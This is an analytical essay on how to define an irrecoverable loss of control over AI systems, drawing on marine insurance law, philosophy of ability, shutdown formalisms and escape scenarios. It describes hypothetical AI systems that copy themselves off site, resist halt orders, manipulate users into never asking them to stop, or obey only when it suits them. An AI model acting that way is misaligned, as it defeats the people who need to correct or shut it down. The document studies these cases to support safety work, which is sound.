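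Nobody seems to have set a figure for how costly regaining control of an AI system must be before the loss counts as irrecoverable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only "extremely costly". Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds even for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

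### Whose budget

A limit of $100 million might suit a mid-sized developer, but a state can afford more, and a coalition of states can afford more still. The payer also affects the price. Suppose the 40 escaped copies sit on machines in several countries. A developer has to persuade each owner to cooperate, a state can compel owners on its own territory, and a coalition can have every owner searched on the same day. With invented limits and prices, the results might look like this:

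| Payer | Limit B | Cost of stopping all 40 copies | Irrecoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $100 million | $340 million | Yes |
| One state | $200 million | $250 million | Yes |
| Coalition of states | $1 billion | $60 million | No |

The coalition could recover control even on the developer's budget, because its legal powers make the search cheap.

Each choice of payer has a drawback. If the limit is the developer's budget, the same escape can count as irrecoverable for a start-up and recoverable for a large company, although the public faces the same danger. Using a state's budget avoids this inconsistency but assumes that the state would step in. Using a coalition's budget also assumes that the coalition will exist when the copies escape. The most defensible approach is probably to record the estimated cost for each payer and state which of them had already agreed to pay.

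### Systems that people depend on

Halting a system can be technically easy but very expensive. Suppose an AI system that clears a country's card payments starts blocking legitimate ones, and its engineers cannot correct the fault. A single command would stop the system, but the economy would then lose $400 million a day for the 25 days needed to replace it, a total of $10 billion. If the cost limit B is $1 billion, the loss of control is irrecoverable. If the country had a rehearsed fallback that could take over in two days, halting the system would cost $800 million and the loss of control would be recoverable.

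Growing dependence on a system can push it over the limit without any incident. If few shops use the payment system and an outage costs $10 million a day, the 25-day halt costs $250 million. Once enough shops have joined that an outage costs more than $40 million a day, the same halt costs more than $1 billion. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can pinpoint when control was lost. A budget helps a little, since the company could track the cost of an outage and see when a halt would become unaffordable.

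Dependence on a system is not by itself a loss of control. A country could not switch off its power grid for a month without disaster, but the grid is under control because its operators can direct and repair it. The harm from halting a system starts to matter once the people in charge can no longer direct or correct it and halting it is their only remaining option.

It is not obvious whether a halt is still an available response if nobody would accept its consequences. The argument that it is rests on the difference between being unable and being unwilling. In the payments case, the staff know the command and can issue it, and we can assume the law permits it. If reluctance counted as inability, decision-makers could make a loss of control count as irrecoverable by refusing to order the halt, and a government that had let a dangerous dependence build up could use that classification as an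 excuse. People also change their minds. A minister who will not stop the system on Monday, while it is blocking grocery payments, may well stop it on Friday if it starts blocking wages, so it would be strange to call control irrecoverable on Monday.

The opposing argument is that the ability to halt a system is useful only if someone would use it. If stopping the system would kill more people than leaving it alone, no responsible official will stop it, and everyone else is in the same position as if there were no switch. Listing the loss as recoverable in a register would then give people false reassurance. A definition that ignores the harm and expense of stopping a system would also count almost any loss as recoverable in principle, since somebody could switch off all the electricity.

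A fixed budget B is a workable compromise. Whether a response counts as available then depends only on whether it costs less than B, not on whether the payer is willing to fund it. This prevents the payer from deciding whether a loss counts as irrecoverable, provided that somebody sets B before the incident. In the running example with a $100 million limit, the operator regains control on day 200 of a loss that counts as irrecoverable. That wording is awkward, and marine insurers have better terms for such cases.

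### The ship that costs more to recover than it is worth

The UK's Marine Insurance Act 1906, in its provisions on *Loss and Abandonment*, recognises two kinds of total loss. A ship is an actual total loss if it is destroyed or if the owner is "irretrievably deprived" of it. It is a constructive total loss if, among other grounds, the owner has lost possession of it and either is unlikely to recover it or would have to spend more to recover it than it would then be worth. For example, if raiders take a ship worth $20 million and recovering it would cost $30 million, the ship is a constructive total loss even if the owner knows how to get it back.

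According to Insurance Law Monthly's *Marine insurance*, this middle category exists only in marine law, while other insurance law divides damage into what can be repaired and what cannot. People counting AI incidents could use it too, calling a loss "constructive" if recovery is possible but would exceed B, and "irrecoverable" only if no amount of money would help.

The Act also counts the full cost of repairing a damaged ship when comparing that cost with the ship's value, even if other parties with a stake in the voyage must contribute to the repairs. Under the same rule for AI, a $340 million recovery would still count as $340 million if a government grant covered $290 million of it.

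Under the Act, the search can continue after a constructive total loss. The owner may treat the loss as partial and keep the ship, or abandon it to the insurer and claim for a total loss. An insurer that accepts the abandonment can take over whatever remains of the ship and keep looking. A similar arrangement for AI would help reduce the risk that an operator stops searching once a loss has been labelled irrecoverable. A developer that reached its limit could hand over its records and the remaining search to a public body with a larger budget.

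Marine law ties the budget to the value of the thing recovered, which transfers badly to AI. The nearest equivalent for an escaped AI system is the harm that recovery would prevent. Suppose stopping the last four copies costs $300 million. If they would otherwise do $50 million of harm, recovery is not worth the money and the loss counts as irrecoverable. If they would do $5 billion of harm, recovery is worth it and the loss does not count. This rule makes sense for deciding whether to continue a search, but in a tally of irrecoverable losses it would tend to remove the most dangerous cases and keep the trivial ones. A fixed B avoids this.

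English judges have also considered a case in which recovery depended on a payment nobody was obliged to make. According to the High Court judgment in vLex's *Masefield AG v Amlin Corporate Member Ltd* (2011), Somali pirates seized the tanker *Bunga Melati Dua* on 19 August 2008, on its way from Malaysia to Rotterdam. Masefield owned two parcels of biodiesel on board, with a declared value of $13.3 million. On 18 September it gave its insurer, Amlin, notice that it was abandoning the cargo, but Amlin refused the notice. About ten days later the shipowner paid a ransom, and on 26 October the ship reached Rotterdam with the biodiesel still on board.

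Masefield argued that the pirates had irretrievably deprived it of its cargo once they took the ship into Somali waters. It accepted that a successful ransom had always been possible, perhaps even likely, but said the court should ignore this. The judge, Mr Justice David Steel, found that the prospects of recovery on 18 September had been good. In the twelve months to November 2008, pirates had released some 30 ships for ransoms totalling more than $60 million. The shipowner paid $4 million for this one, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary. Law Gazette's *Shipping* valued the ship and cargo at $80 million, so the ransom was about 5% of that.

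Masefield lost again in the Court of Appeal in January 2011. Mondaq's *Masefield AG v. Amlin Corporate Member Ltd [2011]* reports the court's view that a seizure by pirates may become an actual total loss, depending on the facts, but that here everything was very likely to be recovered for a comparatively small sum. Inner Temple Library's *Masefield AG v Amlin Corporate Member Ltd (The Bunga Melati Dua)* (2011) records that it made no difference that the owner was not required to pay or that some people might find a ransom morally objectionable.

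The judgment gives some support to the view that a response can be available when nobody has a duty to pay for it. The support is limited, because the courts relied on evidence that the shipowner was likely to pay. A ransom of $4 million for $80 million of property is a long way from a $10 billion halt that every government would refuse. (Whether control that people buy back with a concession has really been regained is a question about contested shutdowns.)

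Masefield, whose loss was in dispute in this case, took no part in the negotiations, but the shipowner's money still counted in assessing whether Masefield was likely to recover its cargo. By analogy, if a government is likely to pay for the search after an AI system escapes from a small company, the company's own funds should not decide whether the loss of control is irrecoverable.

The High Court could judge those prospects as they stood on 18 September, without relying on hindsight, because negotiating and paying a ransom had always led the pirates to release the ship. According to InsureReinsure's account of the appeal, a capture may be an actual total loss if the pirates do not ransom ships and escape with one for their own use, leaving no prospect of recovery. The prospects therefore depend on what captors usually do. Nobody has a similar record of AI escapes showing what it usually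 costs to stop escaped copies.

### One number for harm and for persistence

Stix and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to put prices on loss of control. They wanted a vocabulary to separate minor failures from catastrophes, and built it by working backwards from scenarios others had written.

They counted a passage in the 130 works they reviewed as a scenario only if it narrated the events leading to an outcome or gave a detailed argument for how an AI system could cause one. Forty scenarios fitted an official definition of loss of control, but they could estimate the cost of only 12. For about half of the 12, they found an existing estimate for the same or a very similar disaster, and for the rest they made rough calculations. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others include two engineered pandemics, two disruptions of critical infrastructure and a large-scale war.

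They then scored each scenario on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more and by stopping the harmful process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. Interrupting harm in this sense is close to recovery as distinct from repair, so persistence is the scale that matters for irrecoverability.

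Both scales run from 0, for a cost of $1, to 100, for a cost of $550 trillion, and they are logarithmic, so that each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The scores fall into three degrees:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm but are relatively easy to contain. It ends at about $1.4 billion, which is the 2011 threshold of $1 billion adjusted for inflation and scores 62.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that do great damage and are difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
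- Strict loss of control covers events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. The remaining four scenarios fall here.

None of the 12 scenarios is a deviation, since the cheapest costs about $30 billion. Stix and colleagues infer that the term "loss of control" does not cover events below the national threshold, or any AI incident up to late 2025, when they wrote. That inference seems too quick, because people who write scenarios about loss of control tend to pick dramatic ones, and the filter for concreteness favours outcomes whose cost is easy to estimate. The paper notes that the cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate.

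A more serious weakness is that the severity and persistence scales use the same number. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to estimate the economic impact of persistence separately, because the scenarios rarely discuss it, so they reused the severity estimate. They regard the two as "quasi-equivalent" for the scenarios they plotted and invite others to improve on the method. Because the two values are always the same, all 12 points on the chart lie on a diagonal line.

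They treat cost as a sign of persistence because longer blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises cost more than shorter ones. But this compares events of the same kind, so it does not follow that a costly event of one kind is harder to stop than a cheaper event of another.

The score can misrepresent how hard a system is to contain. In the running example, if the escaped copies did no other damage, the economic impact is the $340 million cost of the response. This scores 58 and makes the case a deviation, which is supposedly easy to contain, even though containment took 200 days. If a trading system causes a $10 billion crash and its operator switches it off a minute later, the case scores 68 on persistence and counts as bounded loss of control, although stopping the system cost nothing.

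The three degrees also have no category for a loss that is permanent but mild. An idle copy of an AI system that nobody can ever reach on a rented server would score near zero on both scales because it does no harm, so it would count as a deviation even if no amount of money could bring it back under control.

Recording the damage a system did separately from the cost of stopping it would fix much of this, since a resource-bounded definition needs the second figure. Scenarios rarely include that cost, but a company with a real incident could record its own spending. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the work, calls the taxonomy approximate rather than numerically sharp. With that caveat, the three labels are useful for discussion but not for deciding whether a particular loss is recoverable.

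### What the largest budgets would buy

Raising B makes an irrecoverable loss recoverable only if the extra money buys a response that works. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, tested this for RAND in an extreme case, an AI system that had spread across the globe and threatened catastrophe. He looked at measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, and excluded more local ones, such as cutting the power to particular data centres.

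The most violent measure is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out electronics on the ground. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The damage is hard to predict, because a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside it tenfold, and the large computing sites that would be the main targets may be well shielded. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

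The United States could also try to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers three ways of doing so:

- **Routing.** Networks find each other by announcing routes. If the largest backbone companies withdrew all of theirs at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and monitoring systems would probably trigger automatic reversals.
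- **The domain name system.** This turns web addresses into the numbers that machines use. Twelve organisations run its root servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. If all of them shut down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI system could go on using the numbers directly.
- **Physical disconnection.** More than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables carry the traffic, alongside satellites and private networks. Vermeer thinks a complete disconnection is impossible in any useful time, though disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

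Each of these would at best contain the system. People would still have to remove the copies by other means, without the internet, and hospitals, banks and emergency services would suffer in the meantime.

The last option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue system needs or to hunt it down. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other options, but it is still speculative. A program strong enough to defeat the rogue system might itself have to escape human control.

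Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a system that has already spread worldwide. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. If he is right, some losses will count as irrecoverable at any B, because even the most expensive responses fall short of the required probability of success, p.

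He also argues that a pulse attack is worth making only if it damages the AI system's ability to act more than it damages humanity's ability to respond. People would need computers, telecommunications and electricity for a second attempt. This makes costs hard to add up, because a failed first attack makes some later responses impossible. Someone with $100 billion to spend may therefore be unable to make two attempts at $50 billion each.

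## Definitions that ask whether humans could have regained control

A counterfactual definition treats a loss of control as irrecoverable once no available response would restore control, whether or not anyone tries one. Time and money matter only because they limit which responses count as available.

The main advantage of this rule is that it covers cases where nobody has tested control. Suppose a company has run an ordering system for three years without ever telling it to stop, and the system has copied itself to machines the company doesn't know about. Nobody has started the clock on a recovery deadline or spent anything on recovery, but the company has still lost control because a halt order would not reach the hidden copies. The loss is irrecoverable if nothing else the company could do would reach them either.

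The rule also classifies the incidents of July 2026 more sensibly. AISI could presumably have ended its runs within an hour at any point, so its loss of control was recoverable throughout. OpenAI could probably have stopped its test run on 27 June, when its on-call staff saw no need to, so its loss was probably recoverable then too.

The drawback is that the verdict on 27 June is only probable, because it depends on what would have happened if staff had stopped the run, and logs record only what did happen. Showing that a loss is irrecoverable is also harder than showing that it is recoverable, because it requires ruling out every available response rather than finding one that would work. This is possible only if the list of responses is short enough to go through.

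### The set of available responses

In the running example, cutting the outside network at hour 0 would have kept all 40 copies on site, so control was recoverable then if the cut was an available response.

Now suppose the same connection serves a hospital and the operator's contract forbids cutting it, so that response is no longer available. If the only other plan is a search that takes 200 days, and the time limit T is 30 days, control is irrecoverable at hour 0, before any copy has left.

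Whether humans could still have regained control on day 10, when four copies are still running, depends even more on what counts as a response. Suppose investigators later find that all four copies were on machines rented from one hosting company, which would have switched them off at once on request. The operator did not know on day 10 where the copies were, but it could have reached the right company within 20 days by contacting all 200 hosting companies in the market at ten a day.

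| Responses that count | Verdict at hour 0 | Verdict on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything physically possible | Recoverable, by cutting the network | Recoverable, by calling the right company |
| Only what staff already know will work and may do | Recoverable only if they may cut the network | Irrecoverable |
| The same, plus systematic searches | Recoverable, by a cut or by a search | Recoverable, by calling all 200 companies |

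A definition that counts every physically possible way of regaining control classes almost every loss as recoverable. But if it counts only the methods staff already know will work, an operator could get its losses classed as irrecoverable by learning as little as possible about what works.

It is better to treat searching for a working response as a response itself. Suppose a system halts when someone types a six-digit code, and the only person who knew the code has died. Typing the right code would take seconds, so a working response exists, but the staff can only guess. At one guess every 30 seconds, they could try 86,400 of the million codes in 30 days, which gives them an 8.6% chance of success. If the required probability p is 90%, control is irrecoverable.

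Philosophers have noticed the same gap between an action that exists and an action that someone can choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (John Maier, 2010; revised with Sophie Kikkert, 2025) describes Anthony Kenny's example of a pack of cards. Kenny could pick out a card that was either red or black on request, but he could not pick out a red card on request, or a black one. Similarly, the staff can type one of the million codes but cannot type the right one on request. The probability p should therefore be assigned to actions that the responders can choose with the information they have, such as "start guessing" or "call all 200 companies".

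Getting permission also takes time. The operator could ask the hospital to agree to the cut, or ask a court for an emergency order. If a judge would rule within two days, "get an order and cut the network" is an available response with a delay of two days. That is too late here, because the copies leave within the hour.

Someone still has to think of searching for a response. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* lists late or distorted information, decision paralysis and too little time to react among the ways people lose control, and any of these could stop a team from finding a response that was available. If the definition counts only responses the team *would* have found, the same loss could be irrecoverable at a badly run company but recoverable at a well-run one. Counting every response the team *could* have found makes the classification depend on hindsight again.

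Courts judge a surgeon by what competent surgeons would have done. To decide whether humans could have regained control, an official could similarly ask what a competent team with the same information, equipment and permissions would have tried, and how long it would have needed to notice the problem and decide what to do. These questions are fairly specific, though experts can still disagree about the answers.

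### Would they succeed if they tried?

Once the possible responses are listed, someone has to judge whether any of them would work. The obvious test is whether people would succeed in halting the system if they tried. This applies what philosophers call the conditional analysis of ability, which holds that a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. David Hume held a similar view in the eighteenth century, and the analysis works for most everyday cases.

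The conditional analysis, which equates being able to do something with succeeding if one tried, goes wrong when people fail by accident. If a good golfer misses an easy putt, the analysis implies that she was unable to make it, which seems false. Kenny gives an example of the opposite error, in which a hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and so counts as able to do it. A single attempt to halt an AI system is therefore weak evidence of whether control was recoverable, since it could fail by accident or succeed by luck.

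Romy Jaster's "success view" of ability, published in 2020, avoids both errors. Roughly, people are able to do something if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. In a definition of irrecoverable loss, the probability p sets that proportion. If p is 90% and an operator's halts work 95% of the time, control was recoverable even when a particular halt failed.

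Another counterexample, from Keith Lehrer, is harder to deal with. A man is offered a bowl of sweets, and he has a pathological aversion to the red ones. He would succeed in taking a red one if he chose to, but his aversion makes him unable to make that choice. The conditional analysis implies that he can take one, yet it seems that he can't.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a highly competent future chatbot trained to maximise the time that a person spends talking to it. The chatbot might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop. Even if it would stop on request, it is odd to say that the user is in control. A definition based only on whether humans would regain control if they tried would not count a loss of control that a system maintains by persuading everyone not to try.

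In 2017 Matthew Mandelkern and others proposed a repair in which people can do something if there is a "practically available" action such that they would do the thing if they tried that action. This is close to the approach taken here, which lists the available responses. But Mandelkern and his coauthors don't explain in simpler terms what makes an action practically available, and Lehrer's case depends on that.

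For AI, one workable approach is to ask whether people who refuse a response would change their minds if they got new information. By this test, a halt that a minister refuses only because of its cost still counts as an available response. If a chatbot has manipulated a user into refusing to stop it whatever the evidence, asking it to stop is not an available response for that user. Someone else, such as the company that runs the chatbot, may still be able to halt it.

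Philosophers also distinguish general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, without a racquet, has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to serve now. Similarly, a company whose skilled shutdown team is on another continent has the general ability to shut a system down but not the specific ability to do so now. Only the specific ability matters for recovery, but the company needs to have it only in time to meet the deadline, T. A team that can fly in overnight therefore counts if T is 30 days but not if T is an hour.

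### Systems that change when someone tries to halt them

Some AI systems might obey every instruction until ordered to halt, and only then resist. Philosophers have studied ordinary objects that behave like this. In 1994, C. B. Martin described an "electro-fink", a machine attached to a dead electrical wire that makes the wire live when a conductor touches it. The machine can also run in reverse, so that a live wire goes dead when a conductor touches it.

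Building on Martin's work, Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as anything put it to the test. He imagines a sorcerer who will cast a spell to toughen a fragile glass the moment something strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but Lewis argues that it is still fragile, because it is a duplicate of the other glasses from the same production line and fragility depends on what the glass itself is like. So the simple analysis, on which a fragile thing is one that would break if struck, is false.

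Operators do not seem to have control over a system that obeys them for years but will move its copies off site as soon as it receives a halt order. The analogy with the glass implies that they have control and would lose it only if they tried to use it. But a glass can be fragile without anyone striking it, while control over a system is useful only if people can exercise it.

Randolph Clarke raised a similar objection to treating human abilities like the dispositions of objects. He argues that if something would stop a person from acting if they tried, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to them, then it is not up to them whether they exercise their capacity to act. The simple conditional gives the wrong answer about the glass but the right one about operators, who cannot halt a system if their attempt to halt it would fail.

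Some philosophers treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries, partly to avoid the counterexamples to the conditional analysis. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) shows that this approach has some of the same problems.

A halt can also succeed if it finishes before the resistance takes effect. Lewis notes that a finkish object need not change instantly. If electrocution takes a certain current for a certain time, a quick circuit breaker will prevent it, even though some current flows first. Similarly, 40 copies may be able to leave during a halt that takes an hour but not during one that takes a second. The outcome can depend on the order of actions too. If the halt order prompts the copies to leave, then ordering the halt first fails, while cutting the network first and then ordering the halt succeeds. "If they tried to halt it" can describe either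 plan, so an observer has to assess each one separately.

Martin's original machine, which makes a dead wire live, also has an equivalent in AI control. Suppose a company has no way to stop its system, but if it called for help, a cloud provider that can switch off the servers would step in. The company lacks control now but would gain it by trying, so the definition correctly counts the loss as recoverable.

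The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a further complication, in which a fragile glass sits inside protective packing. The packing "masks" the fragility by stopping the glass from breaking, without changing the glass. Sungho Choi and others defend the simple analysis by saying that such a glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. Adding a similar proviso to a definition of loss of control, for example that an operator can halt its system "under normal conditions", would be a mistake because the definition should detect interference with the halt.

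The other complication is that an attempt to halt a system can succeed for the wrong reason. A styrofoam dish could make a distinctive sound when struck, and a man within earshot who hates styrofoam could tear the dish apart whenever he heard that sound. The dish would then break if struck, but it is not fragile. Similarly, a system might halt on request only because halting happens to suit its goals. A trading system could stop every evening when its operators tell it to, because the markets are closed and it loses nothing by stopping, yet ignore the same order in the middle of a profitable trade. Anyone who judged it only by what it does in the evening would conclude that the operators can halt it.

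Excluding every response that relies on the system's cooperation would be too strict, because almost any ordinary shutdown relies on the software running its own shutdown routine. A better rule is to list the situations in which people might need to stop the system and require at least probability p of stopping it in each, because an average can hide a failure in one of them. For example, if the trading system faces ten equally common situations and stops every time in nine but only half the time in the tenth, where a halt matters most, its average is 95%. With p at 90%, it would pass on the average despite failing in the tenth situation.

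### Obedience to orders that nobody gives

Carey and Everitt offer the most exact account of what it means for people to be able to shut a system down. Their model is a chain of five events:

- The system takes some action, D₁.
- The human decides whether to request a shutdown. H = 0 stands for a request.
- The system decides how to respond, D₂.
- The system, along with any other agents it has created, either shuts down or keeps running. S = 0 means that all of them have shut down.
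- The human ends up better or worse off by an amount U, where 0 is neutral.

Keeping D₂ separate from S allows for a system that agrees to stop but can't, because it has already created other agents that won't. It also allows for a human who shuts the system down regardless of what it decides.

A system is obedient if

P( S = 0 | do(H = 0) ) = 1

The *do* comes from the mathematics of causation. It means that we imagine someone making the request regardless of what led up to it, instead of looking only at the occasions when somebody did make one. Carey and Everitt contrast this with a weaker condition, which they call obedience "on distribution":

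P( H = 0 and S ≠ 0 ) = 0

This formula requires only that the system shuts down whenever the human requests it. A system that nobody ever asks to stop meets this condition, even if it would ignore the request. The two formulas differ in cases where nobody tests whether the human has control, which a counterfactual definition is meant to cover.

A system is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and the human is vigilant. A vigilant human requests a shutdown whenever the information they have implies that they would be better off with one. A system is cautious if shutting it down would not, on average, leave the human worse off than neutral. Without caution, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

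They prove that such a system never leaves the human worse off than neutral on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks for a shutdown and the obedient system stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down is no worse than neutral.

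A system can also stop at the right times on its own judgement, which Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. One version of their chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user says, but it infers what the user values and so stops whenever it should. The outcomes are good, though the user is not in control. They show this by changing the user's wishes. If the user came to want only to be obeyed, this chatbot would leave them with a utility of −1, whereas shutting down would have left them with 0.

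They call a system non-obstructive if, after a change in the human's wishes and behaviour, it would still do at least as well for the human as shutting down. They prove that a system is both obedient and sure to keep its human vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every such change that does not itself make the human less vigilant. For a definition of irrecoverable loss, this means an observer can identify a system that complies only by choice fairly precisely, by varying what people want and checking whether the system still follows.

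The proof requires obedience and vigilance to hold with probability 1, because any lapse would leave some case in which the human suffers from losing control. A counting rule can use a lower p, since it only has to classify losses, not guarantee safety. Vigilance and caution are also less useful in a counting rule, because they depend on what is truly good for the human, and observers may disagree about that. Observers using the rule only have to agree on what a shutdown is, although Carey and Everitt warn that this gets harder once a system can delegate its work to other agents.

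None of these conditions amounts to irrecoverability, since an operator whose system ignores every request may still be able to cut the power. But the general form of the definition should also include the *do*, so that p applies to what would happen if someone carried out a response, regardless of what led up to it. Otherwise, it is easy to misread real records. Suppose staff ordered 1,000 halts, all during routine maintenance, and 990 worked. The 99% success rate shows very little about what would happen if they ordered a halt while the system was doing something it had reason to continue.

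### The point of no return

Engineers use reachability analysis to find the states from which a machine can still get to a target state. Viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, adds limits that the machine must stay within on the way. The point of no return is the edge of the set of states from which some course of action reaches the target without breaking those limits.

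For a car heading towards a cliff, the target is to be stationary on solid ground. A car travelling at 30 metres per second with brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second every second needs 75 metres to stop. If it is still travelling at 30 metres per second 74 metres from the edge, it will go over, although nothing has happened to it yet and the driver may not have noticed the cliff.

Escaped copies of an AI system can be treated in the same way. Suppose their number grows by 10% a day, and the operator can then find and stop 50 a day. If there are N copies today, tomorrow there will be

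1.1 × N − 50

The point of no return is 500 copies, the number at which they multiply exactly as fast as the operator can stop them. With any fewer, the operator eventually stops them all. An operator that starts at 400 copies stops the last one on day 17. If it waits two days, there are 484 copies, and stopping them all takes 37 days. If it waits three days, there are 532, and it never succeeds.

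A time limit lowers the point of no return. With T at 30 days, the operator has to start at 471 copies or fewer, so a two-day delay is too long. Extra help raises it. If a government sends enough people to stop 60 copies a day, the point of no return rises to 600 copies, and the operator that waited three days can stop every copy in another 23 days. A point of no return therefore depends on who is trying to regain control and what means they have, and it can move after they have passed it.

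No alarm sounds at 500 copies, and 532 copies that are doing nothing harmful look much like 484. In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, made this point about AI risk as a whole. The date that matters, he argued, is not the day an AI gains political control of the world but the day when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so, which could be years earlier. He gave three examples:

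- A developer has a superhuman system safely contained, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe, and rivals will soon release their own.
- Weaker AI systems have become so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down.
- AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the risk seriously.

These are points of no return for a group's influence over the future, which is broader than control over a particular system. In his contained-system example, the developer could still switch its system off, so it has not lost control under a counterfactual definition. The other two examples resemble cases that a definition has to settle anyway. People could halt the profitable systems but won't because of the cost, and the persuasion tools have the same effect as the manipulative chatbot.

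Kokotajlo adds that people may lose influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. Barrett and colleagues likewise describe an "accumulative" loss of control, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until they reach a trigger point. A gradual process can still have a sharp threshold, as the copies do at 500, but people may not be able to locate it. If the operator knows only that the copies are growing by between 8% and 12% a day, the threshold is somewhere between 417 and 625. With 484 copies running, two competent observers could apply the definition correctly and still disagree about whether the loss is irrecoverable.

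### "Cannot be reversed" and "will not be reversed"

Doctors and philosophers have argued for decades over whether death requires that nobody *can* reverse a patient's condition or only that nobody *will*. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1981 model law that most American states have adopted in some form, defines death as the irreversible end of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain.

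The word "irreversible" causes trouble in organ donation. Doctors withdraw life support from a patient who is beyond help, in line with the patient's or family's wishes, and the heart stops. They typically wait between two and five minutes, declare death and remove the organs. During the wait, chest compressions or a defibrillator might restart the heart, but nobody uses them because the patient or family has refused resuscitation.

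The neurologist James Bernat and others argue that "permanent" is the right standard. A loss of circulation is permanent if it will not resume by itself and nobody will restore it. The philosopher Don Marquis replied that a condition doctors could still reverse is not irreversible, so these donors are not yet dead when doctors declare them dead. The permanence standard also implies, strangely, that two patients could be in exactly the same physical condition four minutes after their hearts stopped, yet one would be dead and the other not, because a resuscitation team was on its way to the second. In 2023 a Canadian guideline defined death in terms of permanence, while an attempt to revise the American model law stalled over this and other disagreements.

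A counterfactual definition counts a loss of control over an AI system as irrecoverable if humans cannot regain control. A definition based on whether they will regain it would count a loss as irrecoverable once everyone who could regain control had decided not to try. Under that second definition, if two companies lost control of identical copies of a system running on identical machines and only one gave up, only that company's loss would be irrecoverable.

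Bernat's position has a justification in medicine that does not apply to AI systems. The decision against resuscitation rests on the wishes of the patient, who is also the one who dies, whereas an operator who abandons a search for escaped copies may harm people who had no say. The standard also depends on a prediction about what everyone else will do. This prediction is fairly safe in a hospital, because a refusal of treatment binds the staff. But an operator's decision to stop searching binds nobody else, and a government could take up the search the following week.

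## Partial control over an AI system

Partial control is a state in which some copies, functions or people are within reach of control and others are not. Most real losses of control are probably partial at some stage, so a definition has to settle how to classify them. The three kinds of definition disagree on some of these cases:

- Runaway copies. In the running example, the operator stops 96% of the copies within an hour and 99.6% by day 9, but the last four run until day 200.
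- A recurring fault. An insurer's claims system starts rejecting valid claims. Staff can switch it off in a minute, but the fault has returned at each of 12 weekly restarts, although engineers retrained the system every time. A replacement would cost $60 million and take eight months.
- A stolen model. Thieves copy a company's model and run it on their own servers, where it does whatever they tell it to. Six months later the company still cannot reach those servers, and the police in that country refuse to act.
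- An unreliable halt. An operator tests its halt order every day. The order fails on a random 5% of days and works on the others.

The table uses a time limit T of 30 days, a cost limit B of $100 million and, for the counterfactual definition, a required probability p of 90%.

| Case | Time-bounded | Resource-bounded | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway copies | Irrecoverable | Irrecoverable | Recoverable |
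| Recurring fault | Irrecoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Stolen model, judged for the company | Irrecoverable | Irrecoverable | Irrecoverable |
| Stolen model, judged for anyone at all | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Unreliable halt | Recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable |

The runaway copies exceed both the time limit and the cost limit, as before. Under the counterfactual definition, the loss is recoverable if the search had a 90% chance of success when it began, because the search was available to the operator. This assumes that only a complete halt counts as recovery. If the definition allows four remaining copies, the operator regained control on day 9 for $40 million, and the loss is recoverable under all three definitions.

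The insurer's recurring fault is a loss of control only if control includes the ability to correct a system as well as stop it. Published definitions differ on this. Under the EU's Code of Practice, losing the ability to modify a model might be enough, so the fault might count. The UN panel's wording seems to require that people can no longer stop the system either, and the insurer can stop its system at any time.

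Replacing a system counts as correcting it, so the insurer can regain full control for $60 million, which is under the cost limit. The verdict under the time-bounded definition depends on whether a shutdown ends the loss. Suppose staff restart the system every Monday, the fault appears on Wednesday and they switch the system off on Friday night. After 12 weeks, the insurer has had 12 losses of three days each if every shutdown ends the loss, or one loss of about 11 weeks if control must last 14 days to count as regained. The table uses the 14-day rule.

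An insurer that could manage without the system would leave it off, and few people would call that an irrecoverable loss of control. A register that puts the insurer's problem in the same category as a set of escaped copies would therefore mislead readers. It would be better to record the ability to halt a system separately from the ability to correct it.

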